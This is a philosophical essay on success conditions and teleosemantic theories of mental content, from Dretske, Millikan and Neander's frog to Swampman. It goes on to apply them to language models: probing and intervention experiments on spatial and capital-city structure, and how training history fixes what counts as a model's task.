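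Papineau avoids the circle in another way, by holding that a desire is for the effect that made selection or learning favour desires of that type. He then has to explain how people can want something entirely new, such as to bury a broken phone under a magnolia, or something no desire ever brought about, such as sunny weather. He could answer that people recombine concepts that acquired their contents in simpler desires, though nobody has worked this out in detail. The charge of circularity is therefore not fatal to success semantics, but answering it requires some fact about reinforcement, selection or experience that we can state without mentioning what anyone believes.

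### Recruiting an indicator

Fred Dretske started from reliable signs. In his sense, a state *R* indicates a condition *C* only if *C* actually obtains and, given suitable background conditions,

P(*C* | *R*) = 1.

Like natural meaning, indication cannot be mistaken, because a state indicates that something is so only if it is so. Dretske therefore identified representation with having the *function* of indicating, which allows for error because things can fail to perform their functions.

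In many of Dretske's cases, the function comes from learning. Suppose that some state in a pigeon's brain occurs whenever a lamp is lit, and that pecking a key brings grain only when the lamp is lit. At first the state has no particular effect on the pigeon's behaviour, but with training it begins to cause pecking. In Stephen Stich's summary, the state comes to cause the movement because it indicates the condition, and indicating that condition then becomes its function. If a fault in the pigeon's brain later produces the state while the lamp is dark, the pigeon pecks in error. The lamp both causes the state and explains why the state came to control pecking.

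Dretske himself saw a difficulty with this, which he illustrated with marine bacteria that cannot tolerate much oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and so guide them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still do correctly. Natural selection favoured the magnets because they indicated where there was little oxygen by indicating the field's direction, so it seems to have favoured them for indicating both.

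The problem of the oak and the screen also arises for a creature that makes no judgements. In 1986 Dretske answered that a creature represents the more distant condition only if it can learn any number of new ways of detecting it. A woman who wants to know whether an oak is dying can look at photographs, visit the tree or ask a gardener, and could learn to use other signs as well. Her state therefore could not have the function of indicating a fixed list of signals. Critics dispute whether this works, and it seems to rule out mistakes by senses that don't depend on learning. Dretske later dropped it as a general requirement. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that Dretske's version of the attempt to get representation by combining correlation with function fails, although its failure suggests how to do better.

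### A frog, ninety flies and ten pellets

The standard example in this debate is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. Imagine that a state in the frog's visual system occurs at 100 dark moving specks and at nothing else. Ninety of the specks are flies and ten are pellets that an experimenter has thrown. Then

P(speck | state) = 100/100 = 1,

P(fly | state) = 90/100 = 0.9.

By Dretske's strict definition, the state indicates specks and not flies, but only the flies explain why frogs keep snapping. Suppose that each snap uses one unit of energy, a fly supplies five and a pellet supplies none. The 90 flies supply 450 units and the 100 snaps use 100, so the frog gains 350. If all the specks had been pellets, the state would have correlated with specks just as perfectly, but the frog would have lost 100 units, and frogs that kept snapping in such a place would eventually starve.

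More generally, if a fraction *q* of the specks are flies, the average gain from a snap is 5*q* − 1, which is positive whenever *q* is above 0.2. Selection could therefore preserve the snapping even if seven specks in ten were worthless. So a high correlation with an object is neither necessary for a behaviour to persist nor enough to explain why it does.

Ruth Millikan builds her theory on this fact. She treats a representation as something that passes from a producer to a consumer that uses it. The paper *Teleosemantics* illustrates the idea with vervet monkeys, which look up when they hear one alarm call, run into trees when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. The first call is true if there is an eagle, because that is when looking up helps the monkeys survive. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue.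 On her account, the content of the frog's state is whatever had to be the case when this mechanism did its job in the past in the way that explains why frogs still have it. There had to be food in front of the frog, so ten of the 100 states are false.

Karen Neander asks instead what the producer was selected to respond to. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something else. A frog's visual system is sensitive to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestor had. The state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and none of the 100 states is false. Neander adds a clause to exclude the light that the speck reflects, because the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the speck, and not the other way round.

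| | What the state represents | At a fly | At a pellet | At an experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Millikan** | Food here | True | False | False |
| **Neander** | Something small, dark and moving here | True | True | False |

The last column concerns frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain. They try to catch all sorts of unsuitable things, including their own limbs, and Neander can count these attempts as errors.

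Millikan and Neander can agree about every number in the example and about why frogs kept snapping. The device survived because it responded to specks, which let the frog catch them, which fed the frog and helped it live and reproduce. Millikan takes the content from the step at which the consumer benefits, while Neander takes it from the step at which the producer responds. Jerry Fodor originally posed the problem of indeterminate functions for an imaginary pond where all the flies are specks and all the specks are flies. The pellets remove this coincidence, but the disagreement remains, so better data about correlations would not resolve it.

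Neander's answer fits the science of vision, which usually explains how an animal detects surface features before it explains how the animal recognises anything as food. Millikan's answer seems to make the content too specific. A fly did ancestral frogs no good if it was infected, or if a crow was standing nearby, so perhaps the state means "food that is uninfected, with no crow about". Millikan replies that the visual system has no access to signs of all this, so it cannot have the function of producing states that match it. But this reply makes the content depend partly on what the producer can detect, which is Neander's starting point. In Millikan's favour, animals do seem able to represent things that lie behind appearances. She asks how else a tortoise could think there is food in a certain direction, since nobody can see that something is nutritious.

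Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu raises doubts about Millikan's view. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures, some of which acquire by mutation a state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at something red, such as the rising sun. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, which is the only reason the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state represents a place free of snorf. But a kimu that has never seen a snorf would walk eagerly into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the result, and Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. Still, we would not usually say that the kimu is thinking that a place is free of snorf. If Millikan is right about the success conditions, the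 example suggests that something can enter them without being in mind.

Other philosophers combine the candidates into one content, such as small, dark, moving food, or accept that the content is somewhat vague. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* treats the indeterminacy problem as a leading reason to suspect the whole project might fail. The problem may be less damaging when the question is whether some particular object matters at all. The frog's state could be about food or specks, but neither Millikan nor Neander has any reason to say it is about the moon.

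### Tasks and exploited relations

The division between producer and consumer is hard to apply to a brain because most of its parts both send and receive signals. Nicholas Shea avoids the division by starting with what the whole system achieves. A system has what he calls a task function when it produces an outcome robustly, in response to different inputs and in a range of conditions, and when natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised that outcome. A designer's purposes can replace stabilisation. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not produce this outcome robustly, but one that also closes them in response to light does, to a minimal degree.

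A task function is not enough for representation. The system must also achieve the outcome using internal components that stand in useful relations to things outside it. Such a relation may be a correlation, like the one between the frog's state and flies, or a structural correspondence. On this account, three coins ordered by weight are not about three sisters ordered by age, because nothing uses the order of the coins to achieve anything involving the sisters. Experimenters can test whether a neural network uses an internal structure in this way. But Shea's account assigns contents in a similar way to Millikan's, so it may also assign contents that are too specific.

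Tyler Burge objects that, on theories of this sort, far too many states count as representations. A single-celled paramecium, for example, swims away from light. Selection favoured this behaviour, and the paramecium's direction depends on an internal state that varies with the position of the light. On a simple theory of functions, that is enough for the state to represent light. Some defenders, such as Millikan, accept this. De Souza Filho instead adds a second requirement, that the sensory system produce the same state in response to the same outside feature even as the stimuli reaching it change. Human vision does this when a white page still looks white as evening comes on. The requirement excludes simple creatures and also helps explain why a state is about the page rather than the light.

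Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget raise a more general doubt in an exchange following Piccinini's *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*. They argue that features such as the capacity to misrepresent can exist without the aboutness that people notice in their own thoughts and experiences. Piccinini answers that much of the mind is unconscious and that functional theories explain this part well. But if Mendelovici and Bourget are right, a system could be right or wrong about an object by every functional standard and still have nothing in mind. Explaining how a system has an object in mind would then require something besides an explanation of success, possibly consciousness.

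### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles produces an exact physical double of him. Swampman, as philosophers call the double, behaves just as Davidson would. But Swampman has no history of selection or learning, so on an etiological theory no part of him has a function, and his brain states are neither true nor false. Many people find this conclusion hard to believe.

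The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Millikan and Neander compare the intuition that Swampman has thoughts to the intuition, natural in 1700, that water could exist without H₂O. People may recognise thoughts easily without knowing what thoughts fundamentally are. Papineau holds that his theory describes what thoughts are in the actual world and need not cover merely possible beings. Others reject the historical account of functions. Nanay holds that a trait's function is roughly an effect that *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, and some of Swampman's traits have such effects from the start. Millikan and Neander's reply is harder to accept if Swampman is conscious. When something looks red to him, it seems to him that something red is there, and this experience already appears to have content.

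The Swampman case supports a causal theory less than one might expect. Davidson devised it as a problem for his own theory, which relied on a thinker's history but not on functions. Swampman has never met Davidson's friends, so when he says their names, a causal theorist, like an etiological theorist, must deny that he has them in mind. The two theories differ once Swampman looks at a cup. Because the cup now affects him, a causal theorist who grants that he has thoughts can say that he is thinking of it, whereas an etiological theorist cannot say this until Swampman has learned something.

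Whyte's version of success semantics is also more favorable to Swampman, because it relies on what his states would lead him to do and what would satisfy and reinforce his desires. He has all the relevant dispositions from his first moment. So Swampman is a problem for theories that make success depend on history, but not for the broader claim that having something in mind requires success conditions.

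### Objects never met before

Natural selection has never favoured anyone for thinking about the Eiffel Tower, and everyone who knows of it had to hear of it or see it for the first time. If an object could enter success conditions only after playing a part in selection, hardly any particular object would enter them.

Millikan's answer is that selection can favour a general rule that also covers new cases. When a honeybee returns to the hive, it performs a dance in which it runs forward while waggling. The direction and length of the run correspond to the direction and distance of nectar:

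run with direction *r* and length *l* → nectar in the direction that *r* maps to, at the distance that *l* maps to.

Bees that follow the dance find food if there is nectar at the location the rule assigns to the dance. The rule also applies to a meadow that first flowered this morning, so the dance can be right or wrong about a place that no bee had visited before. Similarly, an octopus has mechanisms whose function is to match its skin to its surroundings. When it settles on an unfamiliar rock, its skin pattern acquires the function of matching that rock, even if no octopus ever had that pattern before.

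For particular individuals, Millikan appeals to mechanisms of recognition. Humans may have an innate mechanism for learning to recognise faces. Once a child has seen her aunt a few times, the mechanism acquires the more specific function of recognising the aunt. If it later responds to a stranger with a similar face, it misidentifies the stranger. The obvious reason its function is to recognise the aunt, and not her twin, is that the child saw the aunt while learning. The function requires that the mechanism be tuned to some individual, and causal contact determines which one.

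This is close to the causal theorist's division of labour, except that the causal contact takes place inside a mechanism that already has a function. The proposal works much better for aunts than for abstract matters. Nobody, including Millikan, has a clear account of how people think about quarks or democracy.

### What a representation is for and what it fits

Robert Cummins's technical use of "target" helps make this more precise. *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (Cummins 1996) distinguishes a representation's content, which is what it is true of, from its target, which is what the system applies it to. Targets in this sense are only some of the objects that enter success conditions.

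He explains the distinction with a chess program that represents positions as tables of squares and pieces. To evaluate a series of moves that would lead to a certain position, *P*₂, the program has to construct a table that represents *P*₂. Instead, it produces a table that represents a different position, *P*₃, which is a stalemate, so it rejects the moves as leading to a draw. The table describes *P*₃ correctly, but it is an error here because the target was *P*₂.

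For Cummins, an error occurs when the target of using a representation does not satisfy the representation's content. Target and content must therefore be able to vary independently. The content cannot depend on how the system uses the representation, or every misuse would change the content to fit. Cummins concludes that content is intrinsic to the representation. This claim is controversial, and Millikan holds instead that use helps to fix content, but one can accept Cummins's distinction between target and content without accepting that content is intrinsic.

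A representation's function specifies a role, and its target is whatever actually fills that role. For example, programmers name a variable CURRENT_POSITION because the rest of the program treats whatever is stored there as a description of the board at that moment. Likewise, if the function of a simple visual system is to represent the arrangement of nearby objects, its target is whatever arrangement is in front of it.

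In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The paper is the target, but the representation she applies to it is true only of cats. Donnellan's guest made much the same mistake. His description did not fit the man with the martini glass, but that man was still the target of his question.

The distinction also suggests a way to avoid part of the dispute over the frog. When the frog snaps at a pellet, Millikan would call its state false and Neander would call it true. On Cummins's picture, they could still agree that the target is the pellet, or at least whatever is at that spot, since they disagree only about what the state ascribes to it. We might therefore know which object a system is right or wrong about before we know exactly what would make it right. To do this, we need an independent way of finding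 the target, which requires knowing the mechanism's function.

### Searching for Vulcan

The chess program's target, *P*₂, was a position that had not occurred, and the program then rejected the moves that would have led to it. *P*₂ could not have influenced the program, yet the program's table was wrong about it. Because a chess position is rather abstract, astronomy offers a more convincing case.

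Urbain Le Verrier's calculations led astronomers to Neptune in 1846. In 1859, he reported that Mercury's orbit was slowly turning a little faster than the pull of the known planets could explain, and he suggested that unseen matter closer to the sun was responsible. Astronomers spent decades looking for a planet there, which they named Vulcan. They searched near the sun during eclipses and watched for a dark dot crossing its face. The planet did not exist, and in 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's motion without it.

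The search for Vulcan could succeed only if there was a planet inside Mercury's orbit and somebody found it. Vulcan didn't exist, so it had no influence on the search. Astronomers looked because of their observations of Mercury, but they were not looking for Mercury. Young (2012), in *Grounding Mental Content*, notes that a thought without a referent is defective only because it purports to be about something. A pain that refers to nothing has not failed at anything. In this sense, the search was directed at something and failed to find it.

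A causal theorist can fairly reply that Vulcan did not exist, so there was no object to enter the success conditions. The condition was general, and any planet of a suitable size and orbit would have met it. So Vulcan shows that a search can aim at an object without being influenced by one, but not that somebody can target a particular existing thing without being influenced by it. The will that leaves a house to a first great-grandchild is an example of the second, because its success eventually depends on one actual person. Le Verrier used the same method to search for Neptune as for Vulcan, but Neptune existed and had influenced him through its pull on Uranus. The two searches had the same kind of success conditions, but only the search for Neptune had a causal chain leading back to the planet he was looking for.

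So neither influence nor targeting implies the other in a given case, but the two relations may depend on each other more generally. The astronomers could look for Vulcan because they already had concepts of planets, orbits and the sun, which they or their teachers had acquired from real things. Piccinini similarly explains deliberate thoughts about things that don't exist by saying that the system recombines representations it already has. Young argues that individual thoughts can lack a referent while the thinker's relation to the world as a whole remains intact, and that a thinker needs some interaction with the world to have beliefs about particular objects. On most of these theories, functions also come from past interactions with an environment. A system might therefore target something that never influenced it, but it is doubtful that it could if nothing outside it ever had.

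Independence does not settle whether a system can have an object in mind when the object influences it but enters no success conditions. Millikan and Neander would say it cannot, because on their theories a state that cannot be right or wrong has no content. A causal theorist can disagree without giving an example of a thought that has no success conditions, because she holds that a belief or desire gets its success conditions from the object it is already about.

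## Testing for resemblance and internal use in a model

On Nicholas Shea's account, a system represents something only if it achieves its results by using internal components that correlate with or mirror things outside it. This is hard to check in a frog, but researchers can read and change any activation in a language model, so they can test whether the model uses a given structure. Such tests are necessary because a resemblance alone is very easy to find.

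### Why resemblance is cheap

In its strict form, a structural correspondence *f* preserves relations in both directions, from the internal *R* to the outside *S* and back:

*R*(*a*, *b*) if and only if *S*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)).

In reply to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world, the mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 how easily a structural resemblance can be found. Suppose four internal states are related by *R*. We can pair them in any way with any four objects, say a spoon, a lake, a hat and a planet, and define a relation *S* that holds between two objects exactly when *R* holds between their partners. The states and objects then match perfectly, but we have learned only that the world contains at least four objects.

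The usual response to Newman's problem is to allow only relations that we would recognise without the pairing, such as distance or age. This is not enough, because the coins still match the sisters if we can choose which coin goes with which sister. If we also fix the pairing in advance, a match is some evidence of resemblance, because two orderings of four things agree by chance only once in 24 times, and two orderings of ten things once in 3,628,800.

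Researchers who study language models decide the pairing in advance. For example, they pair the city of Paris with the activations that the word "Paris" produces. The matches they find are therefore unlikely to be luck, but the pairing relies on what people mean by the word, so it cannot show that the model's states are about the same city. Even when a match isn't luck, the model may not use it.

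### Causal sensitivity and success relevance

Shea imagines that the neurons in a person's brain differ slightly in hue. Someone could pair them with nearby buildings so that redder neurons go with taller buildings. The hues would not represent the heights, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of a neuron. In Williams's terms, the hues fail the test of causal sensitivity, which requires later processing to depend on the relation between internal states that mirrors the external one, and not just on the states themselves.

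A correspondence passes Williams's other test, success relevance, only if the system's success depends on how closely the internal structure fits the outside one. Distances between points in a frog's neural activity might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, and the frog's brain might even use those internal distances. But the frog would catch just as many flies if the asteroids moved, so this correspondence fails the test.

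Place cells in the rat's hippocampus may pass both tests. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations strongly excite one another. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain finds a short route to its goal by running through these connections before the rat moves. If that is right, a rat whose connections matched its surroundings less well would take worse routes.

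Harding's (2023) criteria for representation in language models concern information rather than structure. An activation pattern represents a property of the input if it carries information about that property, the system uses this information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report her view that probing is closely connected to the information criterion. Testing for use requires interventions. Harding is willing to stipulate the model's task, whereas Williams wants to find a task that does not depend on how people interpret the model.

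Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, disagrees with both of them about success, requiring only that a representation enable robust behaviour, which means behaviour that survives small changes in the conditions. For example, a visitor who consistently follows a map of Toronto held the wrong way round will get lost every time, but it is still a map of Toronto. Yetman also drops Harding's criterion of misrepresentation and objects that tying representation to one task makes the concept less useful for explaining what a system does on other tasks.

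The example shows that a good representation can produce failure. But a person drew the map, and it was about Toronto before the visitor misused it. The maps inside a neural network have no such author, and training would tend to remove an arrangement that reliably led to failure. Robustness also does not determine what a state is about. A model that robustly answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France might be using a structure that fits France or one that fits French guidebooks. Success relevance is meant to distinguish between these.

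### Colours and places

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) looked for the structure of human colour perception in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models trained on text. They took the 18 most common colour terms from a survey in which 51 people each named 330 colour samples. For each model, they measured the similarity between the activations for each pair of terms. They then compared these similarities with distances in CIELAB, a three-coordinate system in which colours that are farther apart look more different.

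The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, the share of comparisons that two rankings order alike minus the share that they order differently. With the colour terms in a controlled set of sentences, the best layer of BERT scored 0.24, meaning that about 62% of comparisons agreed. The correlation was statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. However, fastText, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, and one of three tables of word co-occurrences scored 0.17, which was also significant. On another measure, the models did somewhat better than these baselines. Methods that do little more than record which words appear near one another could therefore produce most of the match.

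The evidence about places is stronger. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave the Llama-2 models the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. On places it had not seen, the probe for the largest model accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates (*R*² = 0.91). A more flexible probe reached only 0.93, so most of the information was encoded linearly in the activations. On places within New York City, the linear probe scored 0.36.

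Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the model might encode only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn from its training data where each country lies and put every Spanish town in the middle of Spain. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. The average error for a country rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when it was left out, where random guessing gives 0.5. The probes tended to put places in the missing country in the right direction from other places, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features of its own.

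A probe may also learn from the spelling of names. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the coordinates of the same places from short sequences of letters in their names, without using a language model at all, and reached an *R*² of 0.61. Garg treats this as a floor and asks how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the model's activations cover:

(0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.77.

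The evidence for a world map remains after the correction, but the evidence for a map of New York does not, because letters alone score 0.33 there and borough names and numbers often reveal the location. Garg states explicitly that such scores do not test whether the model uses what the probe finds.

### Adding a capital

In one of the best-known findings about word vectors, Mikolov and colleagues subtracted the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris", added the vector for "Italy", and got a vector close to the one for "Rome" (*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, 2013). This is a structural correspondence, since the same offset goes with the same relation between a country and its capital. But the researchers did the arithmetic themselves. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick asked whether language models do something similar in *Language Models Implement Simple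 Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023).

1. They asked GPT2-Medium, a small language model, for the capital of Poland. They found the layer at which its leading candidate for the next word changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and recorded the vector that this layer had added.
2. They gave the model a repeating string of unrelated words in which the next word would be the name of another country, such as China. Nothing in the string suggested capitals.
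3. They put the recorded vector in place of what several later layers would normally have added, and the leading candidate became "Beijing".

Merullo and colleagues' list contained 248 countries and territories. On average, the intervention raised the capital from about tenth to about third among the model's candidates. It made the capital the top candidate in 21.3% of cases and had no real effect in about 37%. They suspect that the model had never firmly associated some of the less familiar countries with their capitals.

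The effect occurs in ordinary sentences as well as meaningless strings. Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), extracted a similar vector from the components of the model GPT-J that mattered most for naming capitals. When they added it while the model was continuing a sentence about a visit to Italy, the model wrote that the visitor was in Rome, and when the sentence was about Belarus, it wrote Minsk.

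These experiments show that the added vector affects later processing in much the same way for many countries. They do not quite show that the model computes the offset from France to Paris and applies it to Poland, as causal sensitivity to that relation would require. Williams suggests this as an extension of the findings but admits it is speculative.

Experiments that move activations along a scale come closer to testing whether a model uses a map. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model whose activity rose and fell with the release dates of songs, films and books. Holding the neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a work's release. In another experiment from 2023, which Williams describes, Chen and colleagues used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two other models. When they pushed the activations for a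 city's name away from the values for its true location, the models became much worse at naming its country. Pushing the activations toward those values helped only slightly.

More recent work has improved the tools without settling whether such maps are about the world. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) returns to country and capital pairs and measures how often the arithmetic gives a result closest to the right word, which again tests arrangement, not use. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe circuit tracing, a 2025 method in which researchers replace parts of a model with components that imitate them but have far fewer active elements, then follow which internal features affect the output. In one experiment, a feature for a rhyme word that the model did not choose still influenced the line it wrote.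 This is good evidence that processing is sensitive to particular features, but a map also requires that the relations among its features matter.

### Four cities on a line

A small example shows what to look for. Suppose that cities A, B, C and D lie along a straight road at kilometres 0, 1, 3 and 6, and that a model has one number for each, with activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. The activation *a* then fits the position *x* exactly:

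*a* = 0.1 + 0.1*x*.

A researcher swaps the activations of B and D and asks the model how far apart the cities are. If the model calculates distances from these activations, it will answer as if B were at kilometre 6 and D at kilometre 1.

| Pair | Answer before the swap | Predicted answer after it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 km | 6 km |
| A and C | 3 km | 3 km |
| A and D | 6 km | 1 km |
| B and C | 2 km | 3 km |
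| B and D | 5 km | 5 km |
| C and D | 3 km | 2 km |

Four answers should become wrong in specific ways, and two should stay right. The swap reverses the order of B and D but doesn't change the distance between them, so the answer about that distance should stay right. The answer about which of them is nearer the start of the road should now be wrong.

If none of the answers changes, the model is probably not using these numbers, though it may have a second copy elsewhere. Merullo and colleagues had to intervene on several layers at once to get their effect. If all six answers become nonsense, the swap has probably damaged something more general. If the model also starts giving D's mayor when asked about B, the numbers identify the cities as well as locating them.

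Even a perfect result would not show that the model uses the four numbers as a map. It might have memorised the six distances and be using the numbers as labels to look them up. It would then make the same mistakes after the swap, because B would have D's label. To tell the two apart, the researcher can give B an activation that no city had, such as 0.5. A model that uses the numbers as a map should put B at kilometre 4, which is 4 km from A, 1 km from C and 2 km from D, while a model that looks up labels has no entry for 0.5. Only a model that uses the map is sensitive to the relations among the activations, as Williams requires.

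### When text already mirrors the world

The most common error is to infer that a model uses a map of the world because its activations match the world. Suppose writers mention nearby cities together more often than distant ones, so that 60 articles mention both A and B, 20 mention A and C, and 10 mention A and D. The number of articles is then 60 divided by the distance from A. A model that arranged its activations to fit these counts would arrive at the same four numbers, and the swap would have the same effects. The researcher would have shown that the model uses the structure, but not whether the structure's function is to fit the cities or the articles.

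This will happen whenever text mirrors the world. If *f* maps the model's states onto patterns in text, *g* maps those patterns onto the world, and both preserve the relevant relations, then applying *f* followed by *g* gives a relation-preserving map from the states to the world. Abdou and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real possibility for colours, because their tables of co-occurrences contained no colours and one of them still matched colour perception significantly. For places, Gurnee and Tegmark mention earlier researchers who recovered rough relative positions from how often names occur together, though only for a few hundred well-known cities and with fairly weak correlations. Garg's floor does not exclude this explanation, since it measures what can be inferred from the spelling of a name, not from the other words the name appears with.

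Williams proposes looking for cases where the two structures differ. In the example of the four cities, a music festival might lead 40 articles to mention A and D together. The counts would then put D closer to A than C is, although D is twice as far from A. Similarly, "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". A researcher could adjust a model's activations to fit the real capitals better, then to fit the co-occurrences better, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Chen and colleagues tested only the fit with real locations, so their results do not show which structure their models were using.

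Defenders of the textual explanation also have to say which patterns in text they mean. If a model combined thousands of travel reports and worked out where each city must be, its coordinates would in a sense be a statistic of the text, since it had nothing else to work from. No test could favour the claim that the model has a map of the world over an explanation broad enough to include this case. An explanation based on counts of neighbouring words is worth testing because it could turn out to be wrong. It also doesn't matter much that the information arrived through text. The woman who looked at a photograph of an oak could still be thinking about the oak, although everything she knew about it came through a screen.

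Comparing the two structures also requires a standard for better performance. The true answer and the most likely next word are usually the same, but they differ in exactly the cases that would make the comparison informative.

### Whether such tests need behaviour first

Friedman and Duede argue that methods of this kind are too fragile to support claims about what goes on in a model's mind until researchers have studied how the model behaves in many settings. They are mainly concerned with attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions. In one study, a probe appeared to distinguish true statements from false ones but failed on statements that contained a negation, so it was not detecting truth in general. Later probes did better, but a probe trained on labels of "true" and "false" might still be tracking what experts widely believe, because the labels would be almost the same. It also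 can't easily distinguish whether the model believes something or merely accepts it as good enough to act on. We distinguish these in people by changing the evidence or the stakes and watching what they do.

Friedman and Duede take an example from neuroscience. Some fish sense objects in the dark using a weak electric field. Scientists had studied how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that these signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce much narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

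Researchers can similarly miss clear structure in a model when they test for the wrong categories. Garg re-examined probes of a small model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. A linear probe that sorted squares into black, white and empty scored 0.74, which is worse than the 0.80 Garg obtained using only who had placed each disc. But a linear probe that sorted squares into "mine", "theirs" and empty scored 0.99, compared with a baseline of 0.81.

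The best reply to Friedman and Duede is that an intervention is itself a test of behaviour, because the researcher changes an activation and observes how the model's answers change. Changing B's activation to 0.5 could distinguish a model with a map of the four cities from one with six memorised distances, which without interventions would give the same answer to every question about those distances. Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. Checking exact predictions about six distances is such a test, and a much more severe one than checking for a general fall in accuracy. They also accept that work on the insides of models can produce important results, and deny only that it is the whole or the largest part of the story.

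A result in one setting may not carry over to another. Gurnee and Tegmark were surprised by how much worse their probes did when ten random tokens came before a place name. If swapping B and D changed the model's answers about distance but not the routes it recommended to a traveller, the model would be using the map only for a narrow kind of question. Researchers should therefore repeat the swap with itineraries, delivery times and long conversations in which distance comes up only indirectly. If the same mistakes appeared throughout, that would be good evidence that the model uses the map. To show that it *believes* B is six kilometres from A, researchers would also have to vary the evidence and the stakes, as Friedman and Duede propose.

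## Deciding what counts as success for a language model

A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia has made a mistake if its job is to state the capital, but it may have done well if its job is to continue a text as most writers would. Experiments on activations show how a model arrives at its answers, but not which answers it is supposed to give. That depends on some fact about the model that makes one description of its job the right one. Whether any such fact makes the job about anything beyond text is a well-known doubt for models limited to text.

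### An octopus on the telegraph line

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this doubt in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A as B would have. A's messages may be about coconuts, but the octopus has only ever dealt with signals. Bender and Koller therefore conclude that it does not understand what it sends, and that a model trained only on text does not understand what it writes either.

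They expected the octopus to give itself away when A asked for something new, such as instructions for building a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reply in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that current models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version of the story the castaways may never notice the change. This turns the thought experiment from a prediction about performance into a question about whether messages good enough to satisfy A are about coconuts at all.

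Bender and Koller were mainly interested in understanding, but Williams shows that a similar worry arises for success conditions. Coconuts have influenced the octopus by affecting what A and B wrote. But if a system represents only what bears on its success, and the octopus only receives and sends signals, it seems the octopus can be right or wrong only about signals.

Giving the system more senses would not remove the worry. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) imagine implants that record everything people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns from these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would connect the word "coconut" with the look of coconuts and the movements of people who open them, but its training would still reward only predictions that match the recording.

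### When Poland moves its capital

Williams's main example separates two descriptions of what a model does. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news gets little attention, so most people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the model, and it still answers "Warsaw". If its task is to name the capital, this answer was a success before the move and is a failure afterwards, although the model hasn't changed. If its task is to produce the likeliest next word, the answer is still a success.

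Some invented numbers show how far apart these tasks are. Suppose that 95 of every 100 writers still complete the sentence with "Warsaw" and five write "Kraków". Pre-training measures error as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.95 and "Kraków" 0.05 has an average error of

−(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20.

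A model that reverses the two probabilities has an average error of about 2.85, so a model that followed the facts would predict text much worse.

Williams uses training history to choose between the descriptions. Like Shea, he counts an outcome as a success if selection or learning has reinforced behaviour for producing outcomes of that kind. Pre-training changes the weights according to which word came next, whether or not the sentence is true. But when developers fine-tune a model on human feedback, raters may mark an answer down because it is false. Williams concludes that a model with only pre-training has the task of predicting text, while a fine-tuned model can have the task of giving true answers. After the move, "Warsaw" would be a success at the first task and a failure at the second.

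The task of a whole system does not determine what its parts are for. Williams imagines a pre-trained model continuing a text by someone bad at geography. The model might first work out a country's real capital and then replace it with a likely mistake. A component of this model would have the function of matching the real capitals, even though the model's task was only to predict text. Another model might do equally well using only statistics about words.

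This affects how researchers should score their experiments. Chen and colleagues changed the models' city coordinates and judged the effect by whether the models still named the right country. But neither model had been fine-tuned on human feedback, so by Williams's reasoning they should have measured whether the answers became less probable as text. Counting true answers would have been right for a fine-tuned model.

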